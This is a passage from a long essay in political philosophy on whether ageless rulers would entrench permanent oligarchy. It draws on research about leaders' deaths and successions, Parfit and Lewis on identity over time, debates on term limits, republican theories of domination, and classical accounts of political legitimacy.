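Caplan's forecast depends more on world government than on medicine. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports that he puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent, which the organisation considers much too high. In the chapter, he raises the figure to 25 percent if the world becomes a single country, and lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall. He also describes how mortal rulers could handle succession. In a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, a regime uses genetic tests to find people inclined to dissent, instead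 of searching for sceptical thoughts. If such tests worked, a party could have reliable heirs without immortal leaders.

A ruler's mortality can weaken him well before he dies. The political scientist Myron Rush, who wrote *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* while Khrushchev was still in office, thought every personal dictatorship was certain to face a succession crisis one day, and that the prospect of it affected the years before. Zimbabwe's army forced Robert Mugabe out in 2017, when he was 93 and his party was fighting over whether his wife would succeed him, a fight he might have avoided if he didn't age. A participant in the forum discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* was therefore wrong to list him with Stalin and Mao among dictators who ruled unchallenged until they died.

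### What happens when a leader dies

Stalin and Mao were unusual even among dictators. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) looked at whether leaders in general affect economic growth. It compared growth before and after leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the economy. Including other changes of leader would be misleading, since a failing economy can itself bring a leader down. Of the 1,108 leaders in the data, from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 died this way, and 57 of those deaths had good enough growth figures.

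For each death, they compared average growth over the *T* years before it with average growth over the *T* years after. If growth in a country varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², this difference has a variance of 2σ²/*T* even when leaders have no influence at all. They divided the square of each observed difference by 2σ²/*T* and averaged the results across all the deaths. The average, *J*, should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference. If they do, its expected value is

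*J* = 1 + *T*θ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

Here θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between a leader's quality and his successor's. Jones and Olken estimated θ at about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is large. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders, and the effect looked strongest where the autocrat ruled without a party or legislature.

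These results do not mean that a dictator's death is good for his country, because Jones and Olken found effects in both directions, as the World Bank paper *Leader Value Added* notes. In a 2004 draft, they reported that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died, but they left this out of the abstract of the 2005 version.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies is also fragile. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) points out that it rested on only 22 deaths of democratic leaders. It reports that when other economists repeated the analysis with a later edition of the same growth data, they found that democratic leaders mattered but autocrats did not. Easterly and Pennings' own method gave similar-sized effects for both kinds of leader in one dataset and larger effects for autocrats in another. It seems fairly safe to conclude that individual leaders can matter,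 but not that autocrats matter more than democratic leaders.

The oligarchs' subjects would probably care less about growth than about whether the regime might end. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime outlived the ruler in 92 percent of cases among the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. They also found that death in office, unlike most other ways of losing a leader, does not create an opportunity for a change of regime. This may be partly because a dictator who stays in power until he dies has usually built a strong system, and its other members want to keep what it gives them.

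This is less of a problem for Caplan than it looks. The Soviet Communist Party survived Stalin by 38 years, so his death counts as one that didn't change the regime, but it mattered enormously to the prisoners his successors released. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, agrees that the successions after Stalin and Mao brought more reform-minded leaders to power, but attributes their victories to prestige, manipulation and coercion rather than the appeal of their policies. If he is right, the reforms owed a good deal to luck, and another succession struggle might have produced a ruler like Stalin.

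Assassinating an autocrat seems to change a regime more than his death from old age does. Jones and Olken later compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, assuming that luck largely decides whether a bullet hits. Jones told the Kellogg School of Management (2008) that successful assassinations of autocrats led on average to "sustained moves toward democracy". A transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely if the autocrat died than if he survived. A long illness gives a regime time to prepare for the succession, which an assassination does not. Assassins may also choose regimes that are already in trouble, so the same death might have much less effect elsewhere.

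Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how much longer authoritarian rulers would stay in power if they stopped ageing (Wiblin and Harris 2018). Using a statistical model of how a leader's risk of losing power depends on age, he removed the effect of ageing and found that the average reign grew only from about 12 years to about 16. New dictators have many enemies and often fall quickly. Those who survive get rid of their rivals, and their risk drops, then slowly rises again, partly because they are getting old. Like the leaders Svolik counted, most dictators fall to insiders before age can matter much.

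An average reign of 16 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 6 percent a year, which would give a ruler less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 65 years. Caplan gave Stalin an 80 percent chance of lasting that long. Both figures could be right, because Stalin was not an average dictator, and the immortal oligarchs would not be either. Suppose one dictator in 50 would have ruled for a thousand years if he had not aged. Those few would add almost 20 years to the average, so Sandberg's figure of four years is too low to include them. But he could hardly have found them in his data, since every ruler in the records was mortal. His estimate is reassuring about ordinary dictators but provides very little evidence about the rare ones who would matter most.

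### Scientists and voters

Some ideas might also lose their hold only when the people who defend them die. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar fields whose stars lived on. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those fields. Other researchers published about 8 percent more, and their new papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

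Few of the stars could have blocked grants or papers when they died, so outsiders had mostly stayed away for other reasons, perhaps because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in his own field. But a star's death opened the field to outsiders much less when his surviving collaborators controlled journals or funding. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found roughly the same about dictators whose allies stayed in charge.

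Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey asked a similar question about the public in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They examined answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from an American survey that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. If people change their minds for good, their third answer should resemble their second more than their first, but if they only waver around a settled view, it should resemble both about equally. For most questions, the results fitted settled views better. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

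Public opinion can still change quickly without older people dying and being replaced. American support for same-sex marriage rose sharply between 1988 and 2010, and Dawn Baunach estimated in 2012 that about two-thirds of the rise came from people changing their minds. So ageless rulers could change their minds too, though their views would probably change less often than those of a succession of new rulers. The evidence also comes from people whose brains were ageing and who were followed for only four years. Nobody knows whether a person with a permanently young brain would become set in their ways, and a change too slow to notice in four years could be very large after a thousand.

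### Groups that are already immortal

Thomas Hobbes thought that states already had a way to survive the deaths of their rulers. In *Leviathan* (1651), he describes the state as an artificial man made of mortal parts. To avoid falling back into civil war whenever a ruler dies, people must give this artificial man "an artificial eternity of life", by which he means a right of succession. Hobbes wanted the reigning sovereign to choose the next one, and thought that succession was hardest to secure in a monarchy. It is easier in a ruling assembly because the members do not all die at once and the survivors can fill each vacancy. An oligarchy could therefore be immortal in Hobbes's sense even if every oligarch died at 70.

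George Orwell built the society of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) on this idea. A forbidden book inside the novel explains that the ruling Party does not care about passing power from father to son. It admits people by an examination at 16 and will last as long as it can choose its own successors. The book also says that hereditary aristocracies have always been short-lived, whereas the Catholic Church, which recruits its leaders, has survived for many centuries. O'Brien, a Party official, compares individuals to the cells of a body, which can die without harming the whole. The leader whose face is on every wall may not exist, and if so, he cannot die either.

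If Orwell is right, personal immortality adds less than Caplan feared. It still adds something, because replacements are never exact. Suppose each leader's values correlate at 0.95 with the previous leader's, and each leader rules for 20 years. After a thousand years and 50 successions, the correlation with the founder's values is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. Very little of the founder's outlook would remain, even though every leader had chosen a close match. A party can slow this drift with doctrine and examinations, and machines might slow it further, but an ageless founder doesn't need a successor.

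An immortal ruler may also be worse than any successor would be. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, which discusses the book inside Orwell's *1984*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty risk-takers who truly believe in the cause. He expects a revolutionary dictatorship to improve little until the whole founding generation has died. In an immortal oligarchy that generation would never die, so the regime might never improve unless holding power changed its founders.

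Immortality would also change why rulers care about the distant future. Mortal founders who plan for the next thousand years have to care about an ideology, or about descendants they will never meet. Orwell's Party needs a great deal of indoctrination to persuade its members that they live on through it. As MacAskill notes, selfishness is enough to make ageless rulers plan that far ahead. Selfishness is much more common than devotion to an ideology or to distant descendants, so immortality could greatly increase the number of rulers who try to keep power indefinitely.

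But agelessness creates a problem that Orwell's Party does not have. In an ordinary dictatorship, an ambitious deputy can wait for the leader to die. If the leader never dies, the deputy must either give up hope of taking over or try to remove the leader. Sandberg said that dictators should watch the powerful people around them, who may eventually get "fed up on waiting". Able outsiders would have the same complaint. Orwell's Party can admit them before they become dangerous, but an oligarchy whose posts never fall vacant cannot. Immortality would abolish the succession crisis but give insiders a stronger reason to attempt a coup. The oligarchs could tolerate the resentment only if their guards did not share it.

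### One ruler or many?

An immortal ruler might not remain one person. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis considers Methuselah, who lived for 969 years according to the Bible. In Lewis's version, Methuselah still remembers his childhood at 100. By 150 he has hardly any memories from before the age of 20, and when he dies he remembers almost nothing from before he was 839. Lewis held that a person survives through connections between mental states, and these connections fade with time. If two moments in Methuselah's life belong to the same person only when they are no more than 137 years apart, then every 137-year stretch of his life is a person, and infinitely many overlapping people share his body. About seven of them, laid end to end, would fill his life. The figure of 137 is arbitrary, but any limit shorter than his life would also produce infinitely many people.

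Derek Parfit gave a fuller account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting beliefs. It is strong if there are at least half as many links as normally hold in a person's life from one day to the next. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, so a ruler aged a thousand could be continuous with the young man who seized power but share almost none of his memories or aims. Parfit thought that these relations, not identity itself, are what matter in survival. By that standard, the old ruler might be no closer to the young one than Orwell's Party leaders are to their founder.

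Whether philosophers count one ruler or seven hardly matters to the subjects, who are under somebody's control either way. Their prospects depend on how fast the ruler's values change. In the earlier example, the line of successors lost about 5 percent of its resemblance to the founder every 20 years. An ageless ruler whose values drifted by about a quarter of 1 percent a year would move just as far from his original values. Memories may also fade faster than values, since people often keep prejudices long after forgetting where they got them.

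The ruler might be able to stop his beliefs and values from changing. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that a zealot might use this to make his faith immune to evidence. Such a ruler could forget his whole youth and still want exactly what he wanted then. Agelessness alone doesn't give him this power, and a ruler who had this power could presumably also keep his successors' values from changing.

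Fading connections weaken the selfish motive for ruling for ever. Parfit argued that a person can reasonably care less about his distant future if he will have few connections with the person he will then be. A 50-year-old oligarch might feel no more concern for himself at 1,000 than for a remote descendant. But he could still rule for a million years without planning to, because if he always cares about the next 50 years, he will always have a reason to secure them.

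Promises are more affected. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He tells her to regard the man who asks as somebody else. An oligarch who sincerely promised to give up power in 500 years would likewise need somebody able to hold him to it. Otherwise his subjects would be relying on someone who was almost a different person from the man who made the promise.

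### Could term limits do the work of death?

Ethicists have argued about these effects for decades, though not with oligarchs particularly in mind. Hans Jonas thought that a world without death would soon have no room for children, and so would lose the people who see everything for the first time. *The Case for Enhancing People*, a New Atlantis essay that defends life extension, quotes Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's bioethics council, as calling our finitude a blessing for everyone, "whether he knows it or not". In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Francis Fukuyama calls longer life a negative externality, meaning that each person has good reason to want it but harms everyone else by having it. The harm he has in mind is the loss of generational succession, which he considers extremely important to human society.

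Caplan disagreed, arguing in a reply quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Immortality Will End in Communism* (2009) that talented young people in a fairly free labour market need not wait for anybody to retire. They can move to another employer or, if every existing firm resists change, start their own. This is a good answer for an advanced market economy, where an old firm can fail while its owners live on. But it depends on having somewhere else to go, which the immortal oligarchs' subjects lack. The stagnation that Fukuyama fears would therefore be much worse under their rule than in a world where everybody lived for a very long time and remained free to compete.

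John K. Davis's book *New Methuselahs* (2018) defends life extension by weighing such harms against the years of life that people would lose without it. A ban would seriously harm each person who wanted treatment, so its supporters would have to show that the social harm was serious and hard to prevent in any other way. Sandberg thinks the social harm would be easy to prevent with term limits, perhaps a rule that nobody may hold the same job for more than a century. The online post *Forever Leaders* also raises term limits as a possible answer to dictators who no longer die.

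Elections and term limits already keep democratic leaders from growing old in office. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the difference to the regular turnover that democratic institutions produce. Longer human lifespans would presumably widen the gap.

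Term limits would not do everything that death does. They would remove a president from office, but like Krugman's evergarchs, he would still have his money, his friends and several more centuries to use them. They would not remove voters either. If changes in public attitudes depend on older generations dying, a society of ageless people would have to take the vote away from its oldest members to get the same effect, and few democrats would accept that.

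Term limits also need somebody to enforce them, so they are least useful against the rulers who most need to be limited. Stalin could have ignored a term limit, but he could not prevent his own death. China limited its president to two terms until 2018, when its legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two.

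## What is wrong with permanent rulers who treat everyone well?

In the kind version of the case, the oligarchs run good hospitals and honest courts, and they never hurt anyone. Their subjects can marry, travel, worship and complain as they please, but they can never replace or overrule the oligarchs. Anyone who still thinks this world is badly wrong has to object to something other than suffering.

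### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces one such objection to ancient Rome. The Romans called a master's relationship to his slave *dominatio*, and they thought the slave unfree however much the master let him do. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit says they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. Hare's Juba has many such masters. Philosophers who share this idea of freedom call themselves republicans, in a sense unrelated to the American party.

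Applied to the oligarchs, their argument has four premises:

1. Someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, deceive you about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things.
2. Someone dominates you if they can interfere at will in the choices that matter most for living well in your society, such as where to live, what to say and whom to associate with.
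3. They can have this power without using it, and without being at all likely to use it.
4. You are free only if nobody dominates you.

The oligarchs control the police, the courts and the factories, so they could interfere with any of these choices at any time. Their subjects are therefore not free, even if nobody has ever stopped them from doing anything.

The fourth premise needs the most defence. Pettit imagines an employer who could sack you for speaking out about politics but lets you say what you like at election time. You speak freely in one sense, but only with the employer's permission. Pettit calls this latitude rather than liberty. He thinks people have enough protection from one another's power, even if it is imperfect, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test.

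On Pettit's view, the oligarchs' goodwill would not provide that security. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes an earlier book in which Pettit says freedom requires independence even from "the goodwill of others". A master who sincerely believes that cruelty is wrong may still be cruel out of weakness or malice. Pettit therefore wants an external check, though he accepts an internal one if it makes the person unable to act, as a phobia would. This exception could matter for rulers who can edit their own minds. An oligarch who had made himself permanently incapable of harming his subjects would not dominate them in that respect, but one who could undo the edit whenever he liked still would.

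### Standing below the rulers

Relational egalitarians care less about how much each person has than about whether people relate to one another as equals. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson 2019) summarises Elizabeth Anderson's view that justice requires everyone to be continuously able to function as a full member of a democratic society. The kind oligarchy fails this test. But Anderson's idea of equality already includes democracy, so her argument will not persuade a reader who doubts that equals need a vote.

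Niko Kolodny's version assumes less. He thinks each of us has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit explains, Kolodny does not object to every inequality of power, authority or unearned regard. An inequality can be less objectionable if it is brief, limited to certain settings or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some deeper way. A driving examiner has power over you for less than an hour, in one matter, and you can book another test. The oligarchs' power lasts forever, covers everything and cannot be escaped. Permanence is therefore part of Kolodny's objection from the start.

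Kolodny thinks greater power alone does not make someone your superior. That person must also use the power or endorse having it, or you must submit to it. Pettit thinks this makes the problem too easy to solve. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald had only goodwill towards her and regretted his power, Kolodny would have no objection left, even though Nora would still need Torvald's permission to do anything important.

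The oligarchs would be harder to excuse. They govern, so they use their power every day, and they can hardly claim to regret their rule after going to such trouble to make it permanent. Their kindness may even make matters worse. Kolodny counts gratitude to the powerful for using their power benignly as a form of submission, and subjects with excellent rulers would have many reasons to feel grateful.

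Kolodny allows that officials can hold great power without becoming anyone's superior. To do so, they should have good impersonal reasons for what they do, obey their own laws, answer to the citizens and give them equal influence over decisions. Scrupulous oligarchs could act for impersonal reasons and obey their own laws. They could not give their subjects equal influence without ceasing to be oligarchs, but Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is necessary. His theory may therefore give weaker grounds for objecting to a very conscientious oligarchy than its egalitarian starting point suggests.

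Kolodny thinks that only a human being can outrank another human being. On his view, the rule-bound version would also be less objectionable, because a constitution that nobody controls would not put anyone above anyone else. But republicans could still object if the machines that enforced it had a will of their own.

### People who decide nothing

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill worries more about what kind rule does to the people under it. He rejects the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. For the sake of argument, he grants the despot good laws, light taxes and honest judges, although he notes that one man would have to be "all-seeing" to achieve this. He then asks what sort of people would live in such a country.

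Mill expects a good despot's subjects to be passive. Few people will think hard about a question unless their thinking might make a difference, and under a despot it makes no difference to public questions. Some people still use their intelligence in private business, science and the bureaucracy, but most stop following public affairs and then stop caring about their country. Taking part has the opposite effect. Mill thinks that sitting in the assembly and on juries educated ordinary Athenians far beyond any other people, and that jury service did the same to a lesser degree for the English lower middle class. A juror has to weigh interests that are not his own and decide by a rule other than his own preference.

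This makes kindness itself dangerous. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has secured his pleasures, but a good one insists on improving how they run their lives. Mill's example is Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations tied French manufacturers to fixed processes. The despot also cannot educate his subjects out of their passivity and expect them to stay obedient, because any real education makes people want to control their own affairs.

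A gentler despot might permit a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill concedes that this would remove much of the harm, but it would also create a public opinion that sometimes opposed the ruler. If the despot gave way to it, he would be a constitutional king, "distinguished only by being irremovable". If he neither gave way nor suppressed it, Mill was sure he would eventually lose. The immortal oligarchs need not fear losing, so they could let their subjects argue forever without changing any policy. Mill observed that effort is deterred more effectively by "the certainty of its impotence" than by active discouragement, so an invincible ruler's tolerance may be worth less than Mill supposed.

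Mill's evidence is thin, consisting of the quality of Athenian speeches and generalisations about the French, the Spanish and "Orientals" that are mostly prejudice. Kind oligarchs could also let their subjects run towns and companies and serve on juries, and keep only the largest decisions for themselves. The subjects would then lose only the practice of making those largest decisions, and few citizens of a large democracy get much of that practice either.

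### Judging power by its results

Arneson thinks the right political system is whichever available one would have the best consequences by impartial moral standards. He expects this to favour democracy in many modern settings, but he thinks kind oligarchs ought to rule if they would do it better than anyone else. He can accept everything Mill says about passive subjects and count their passivity as one bad result among others.

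He also argues that people who care about equality or domination might prefer an autocrat. A leader with unrivalled power might use it to keep everyone else equal. In a democracy like mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, by contrast, a permanent Protestant majority could pass laws that put Catholics below Protestants in many ways, even if every Catholic kept the vote. The leader's society might contain far less of the inequality that Kolodny dislikes. One harmless autocrat might also protect millions of people from violent neighbours and abusive bosses. Republicans can agree that this is the better deal and still regard the autocrat's power as an evil.

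Arneson uses the example of a mountain to argue that there need be no loss at all. Five strangers are roped together on a dangerous slope. Three are experienced climbers, and the other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal say. The three are stronger and force the others to follow their decisions. Arneson sides with the experts. To answer the objection that we tolerate such coercion only in an emergency, he makes the mountain so tall that the five will spend the rest of their lives climbing down it. He thinks this does not weaken the case for letting the experts rule.

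But after 20 years on the slope, the two beginners would know it about as well as the others, and the experts would no longer have a reason to be in charge, unless they had kept the beginners from learning. The oligarchs have a stronger case than the expert climbers, because a ruler with a thousand years' experience will always know more than a subject who dies at 80. But they have this advantage only if they alone have a treatment for ageing. If they shared it, a thousand-year head start would count for little after 50,000 years. If they could share it and chose not to, they would be keeping their subjects ignorant by letting them die, which is not treating them well.

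Arneson also supposes that the beginners may untie themselves and go down alone if they prefer. The oligarchs' subjects have no other way down.

### When interference is almost impossible

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the idea that unused power makes people unfree in some special way. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter asks whether republicans have identified anything that an ordinary liberal account of freedom would miss. On the liberal account, a powerful person reduces your freedom to the extent that he is likely to stop you from doing things, including things you have no wish to do. Carter and Shnayderman cite Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines. A closed line limits where you can go even if you never planned to take it. A slave whose master would beat him for insolence is therefore unfree to be insolent, however polite he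 is.

Arneson, citing Kramer, imagines a troll who lives under a bridge. The troll could stop anyone from crossing, but he is firmly disposed not to, and everybody knows it. Arneson points out that Pettit's two tests give different results here. The troll has the power to interfere, so he dominates people who cross. But they have no reason to fear him or defer to him, and he might feel insulted if they bowed. Arneson then puts trolls beside every road, so that the freedom to travel is at stake, and he thinks the two tests still conflict.

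Suppose the oligarchs are as reliable as the troll, and the chance that they turn cruel is one in a million each year. A subject who lives for 80 years has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of seeing it happen, so on the liberal account she is almost perfectly free from that danger. Her chance is the same whether the regime ends a century after her death or lasts forever. Yet over a million years, there is about a 63 percent chance that the oligarchs will turn cruel to somebody. On the liberal account, therefore, no individual subject has a reason to object to permanence, even when it will probably end badly for someone else.

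The probability of cruelty can stay near zero for ever only if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, just as the rulers' own risk of losing power had to. If we assume it does, the liberal complaint about cruelty almost disappears, for everyone who will ever live. Pettit would say that people could still complain about being in the rulers' power. He distinguishes this from a worry about how likely someone is to interfere, and holds that only the worry about interference should shrink as the probability does.

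On the liberal account, subjects are still unfree in one respect, which no stipulation can remove. Permanent rulers must be disposed to stop any serious attempt to end their rule, or their rule would not be secure. The probability of interference may be near zero for a subject who marries, prays or moves house, but it is near one for a subject who organises to replace the oligarchs. She is unfree to do that even if she never wants to. A citizen of a democracy can't remove the government alone either, but nobody will stop her from joining others who want to. This restriction may seem minor to someone who counts how many options are open, but it will seem more serious to anyone who thinks that some options protect all the others.

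Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, offers a compromise in which a kindly master leaves the amount of a slave's freedom largely intact but makes that freedom less valuable. This lets liberals agree that something is wrong with being a well-treated slave without making the awkward claim that the slave might as well be in chains.

The oligarchs' subjects would not know that their rulers will always treat them well, as we have stipulated. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, considers members of minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or sexual harassers. She argues that, in some circumstances, whether they are free depends on how much risk they are warranted in believing they face. The oligarchs' first subjects would have good reason to be afraid. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to estimate a risk from the past record alone. After ten years without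 cruelty, it gives an 88 percent chance of some cruelty in the next 80 years. After a thousand such years the chance is about 7 percent, and after 100,000 it is less than a tenth of one percent. If freedom depends on warranted beliefs about risk, the subjects would be freer the longer kind rule had lasted.

### Could anyone be free of domination?

Simpson thinks Pettit's distrust of goodwill has implications that go too far. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. If one master is hostile, the slave depends on both of the others refusing to join in. Simpson thinks the slave is just as dominated if all three are benevolent, because he still depends on their not changing their minds.

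Simpson's more realistic example is a young Dalit, from the group once called "untouchables", who draws water from a village well. He carries a knife and could fight off any one attacker. Every villager has sincerely given up the caste system, so nobody wants to attack him, but only their convictions stop them from doing so together. If their goodwill is no safeguard, he is not free. Neither are the rest of us, since we all live among people who could gang up on us. Pettit cannot simply ignore such alliances, because he relies on citizens' ability to combine against their government. Simpson argues that if they can do that, they can also combine against a neighbour.

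Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), and Pettit has since developed the answer. The answer is that a crowd that might combine is not yet an agent with the power to do anything. A democratic constitution gives citizens ready-made plans for voting, protesting and going to court, but no plan for persecuting an individual. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road without being able to mount a joint attack on cyclists. But Pettit accepts that a café full of hostile racists would dominate a customer if each racist knew the others would back him up.

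The reply works well for millions of strangers but less well for the village. Neighbours there could form a plan in an afternoon, and the Dalit seems to have become free because people changed their minds about him, which looks a lot like protection by goodwill.

Whoever is right, the oligarchs are dominators, because they are already organised and know their own strength. But if Simpson is right, their subjects would have a similar complaint in any society. Simpson says even kings and generals are vulnerable to alliances, so a single ruler whom no alliance could overthrow might be the only free person in the world. He concludes that freedom has to depend partly on civic virtue. Relying on the oligarchs' virtue is still different from relying on our neighbours', because our neighbours also have to rely on ours.

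### Ten years, a lifetime and for ever

Suppose three equally kind rulers have complete power. The first has an incurable disease that will kill him in ten years, the second will die of old age in 50, and the third will never die. The example uses a disease to end the first ruler's reign because a court that could remove him after ten years would be an outside check on his power, and the rulers would then differ in more than how long they rule.

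On any given day, all three dominate their subjects equally. A republican who objected only to this domination would say that permanence adds more of the same wrong. A woman who is 30 when the ruler takes power and dies at 80 would spend 50 years under either the second ruler or the third, and both could treat her the same way. If the ruler's immortality makes her situation worse, it must be because it changes what she can expect or because she cares about what happens to other people.

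Mill held that freedom has its full effect on people's characters only if they are full citizens or are "looking forward to becoming" citizens. Subjects of the dying ruler have ten years to prepare for governing themselves, and subjects of the second ruler can at least prepare their children. Under the third, nobody has any reason to prepare. Similarly, a prisoner who will never be released has already lost something that a prisoner with ten years left has not, though both are locked up now. To that extent permanence is a new wrong, and the third ruler's subjects suffer it from the first day of his reign, long before the reign is unusually long.

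Permanent rulers also lack a justification that temporary ones can have. Mill was willing to accept a temporary dictator in extreme circumstances, provided that he used all his power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free, as Solon did in Athens. A ruler who intends to stay forever cannot claim to be doing that.

In another respect, a mortal ruler may be more dangerous. Mill thought that nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus had left the Romans without the spirit to resist Tiberius. A ten-year reign might be too short to do this much damage, but a 50-year reign is long enough to make people passive, and a worse ruler may follow. An immortal Augustus would have had no successor, so his subjects would have had less need of the ability to resist that they had lost.

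People born later have a complaint of their own. Schmidt and Barrett note that some republicans think earlier generations dominate later ones, because they have uncontrolled power to influence later people's lives. A dead founder can do this only through what he left behind and cannot punish disobedience, but an ageless ruler can interfere with each new generation. People born a thousand years into his reign never had a chance to refuse him, though whether that affects his right to rule is a separate question. Each of them may live under him no longer than the first subjects did, so permanence mostly increases the number of people he dominates.

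Someone who judges rulers by results will count those people too. Schmidt and Barrett discuss an argument that when enough is at stake, consequences should largely decide which institutions we choose, whatever our other objections. The stakes are highest with a ruler who never dies, so this argument gives his results the most weight. That helps his case if he really does govern better than anyone else could, but it also raises the standard of proof. A ruler who will die in ten years only has to be better than the alternatives until then, and if we are wrong about him, the mistake will soon end. To justify an immortal ruler, we would need to know that nobody will ever think of a better way to live than under him.

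## Could permanent rule by a few be legitimate?

A ruler can govern better than anyone else would and still have no right to govern. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what gives a ruler that right, and these accounts differ on whether immortal oligarchs could have it. Thomas Hobbes's account comes closest to supporting their rule.

### Protection and consent

Hobbes thought that people without a government would be in constant danger from one another, so it would be rational for them to give up their rights to a sovereign who could protect them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought a conqueror whom people promise to obey out of fear had as much right to rule as a sovereign they have chosen. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he holds that subjects must obey for as long as the sovereign can protect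 them, and no longer. He also says that the founders of a state intend its sovereignty to be immortal, but that foreign wars and internal quarrels tend to end it. The oligarchs have no foreign enemies and can put down any revolt, so on Hobbes's account their right to rule might never lapse.

Much of the harsh version passes Hobbes's test too. Hobbes held that King David wronged God but not Uriah when he had Uriah killed, because Uriah, like every subject, had authorised whatever his sovereign did. Subjects may still refuse to injure themselves, resist anyone sent to kill them, and escape if the sovereign keeps them in chains, but they may not defend another innocent person. Oligarchs would therefore lose their right to obedience if they imprisoned everybody, but not if they occasionally murdered an innocent person. A test this easy to pass seems unable to distinguish a right to rule from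 the power to rule, and critics have long accused Hobbes of missing the difference.

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke says that nobody can come under another person's political power "without his own consent". He thinks anyone who owns land, rents a room for a week or merely travels on the highway tacitly consents to the local laws. But this consent lasts only as long as they stay, and they may leave to join another state or help found one on unclaimed land. The oligarchs' subjects have no other state to join and no unclaimed land, so staying does not show that they consent.

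Locke also limits what people can consent to. In an earlier chapter of the treatise, he objects to an absolute ruler whom everyone must obey "whether led by reason, mistake, or passion". Even a signed contract would therefore not give the benevolent oligarchs the unlimited power they have. Their good government does not make up for the missing consent either. John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, argues that if living under a state is morally better than having no state, that justifies having states in general, but it does not give a particular state the right to command a particular person, who may have agreed to nothing.

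David Hume thought that ordinary states would also fail Locke's test. In *Of the Original Contract*, he argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Saying that the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by remaining there, when he would drown if he left. Hume exaggerated the peasant's position to make a point, but his description fits the oligarchs' subjects almost exactly.

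Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but he thought it so rare that legitimate governments must have some other foundation, and he found one in the benefits of government. He also observed that a nation gradually gets used to a ruling family it first regarded as usurpers. This could help immortal oligarchs, who would rule long enough for people to get used to them. However, the usurpers Hume described died, and their subjects came to accept grandchildren who had taken no part in the violence. An ageless usurper would remain in power and still be responsible for whatever he did to gain it.

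### Terms that everyone could accept

John Rawls asked what could justify political power to people who disagree about religion and morality. He thought such power always needs justifying because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Public Justification* quotes him, "political power is always coercive power". Even kind oligarchs' power would be coercive, since they would stop anyone who tried to replace them. Under Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, rulers may use such power only in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse.

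Rawls does not require every law to please everyone, and he thinks an unjust government can be legitimate. The kind oligarchs still fail his test, because a subject could reasonably reject any reason they gave for denying her a share in political power for her whole life. They would fail even if she were content, because Rawls is concerned with what people could reasonably endorse. The rule-bound version does better, since a permanent constitution that guaranteed free speech, religious liberty and regular elections might satisfy him, at least if people could reasonably accept being unable to amend it.

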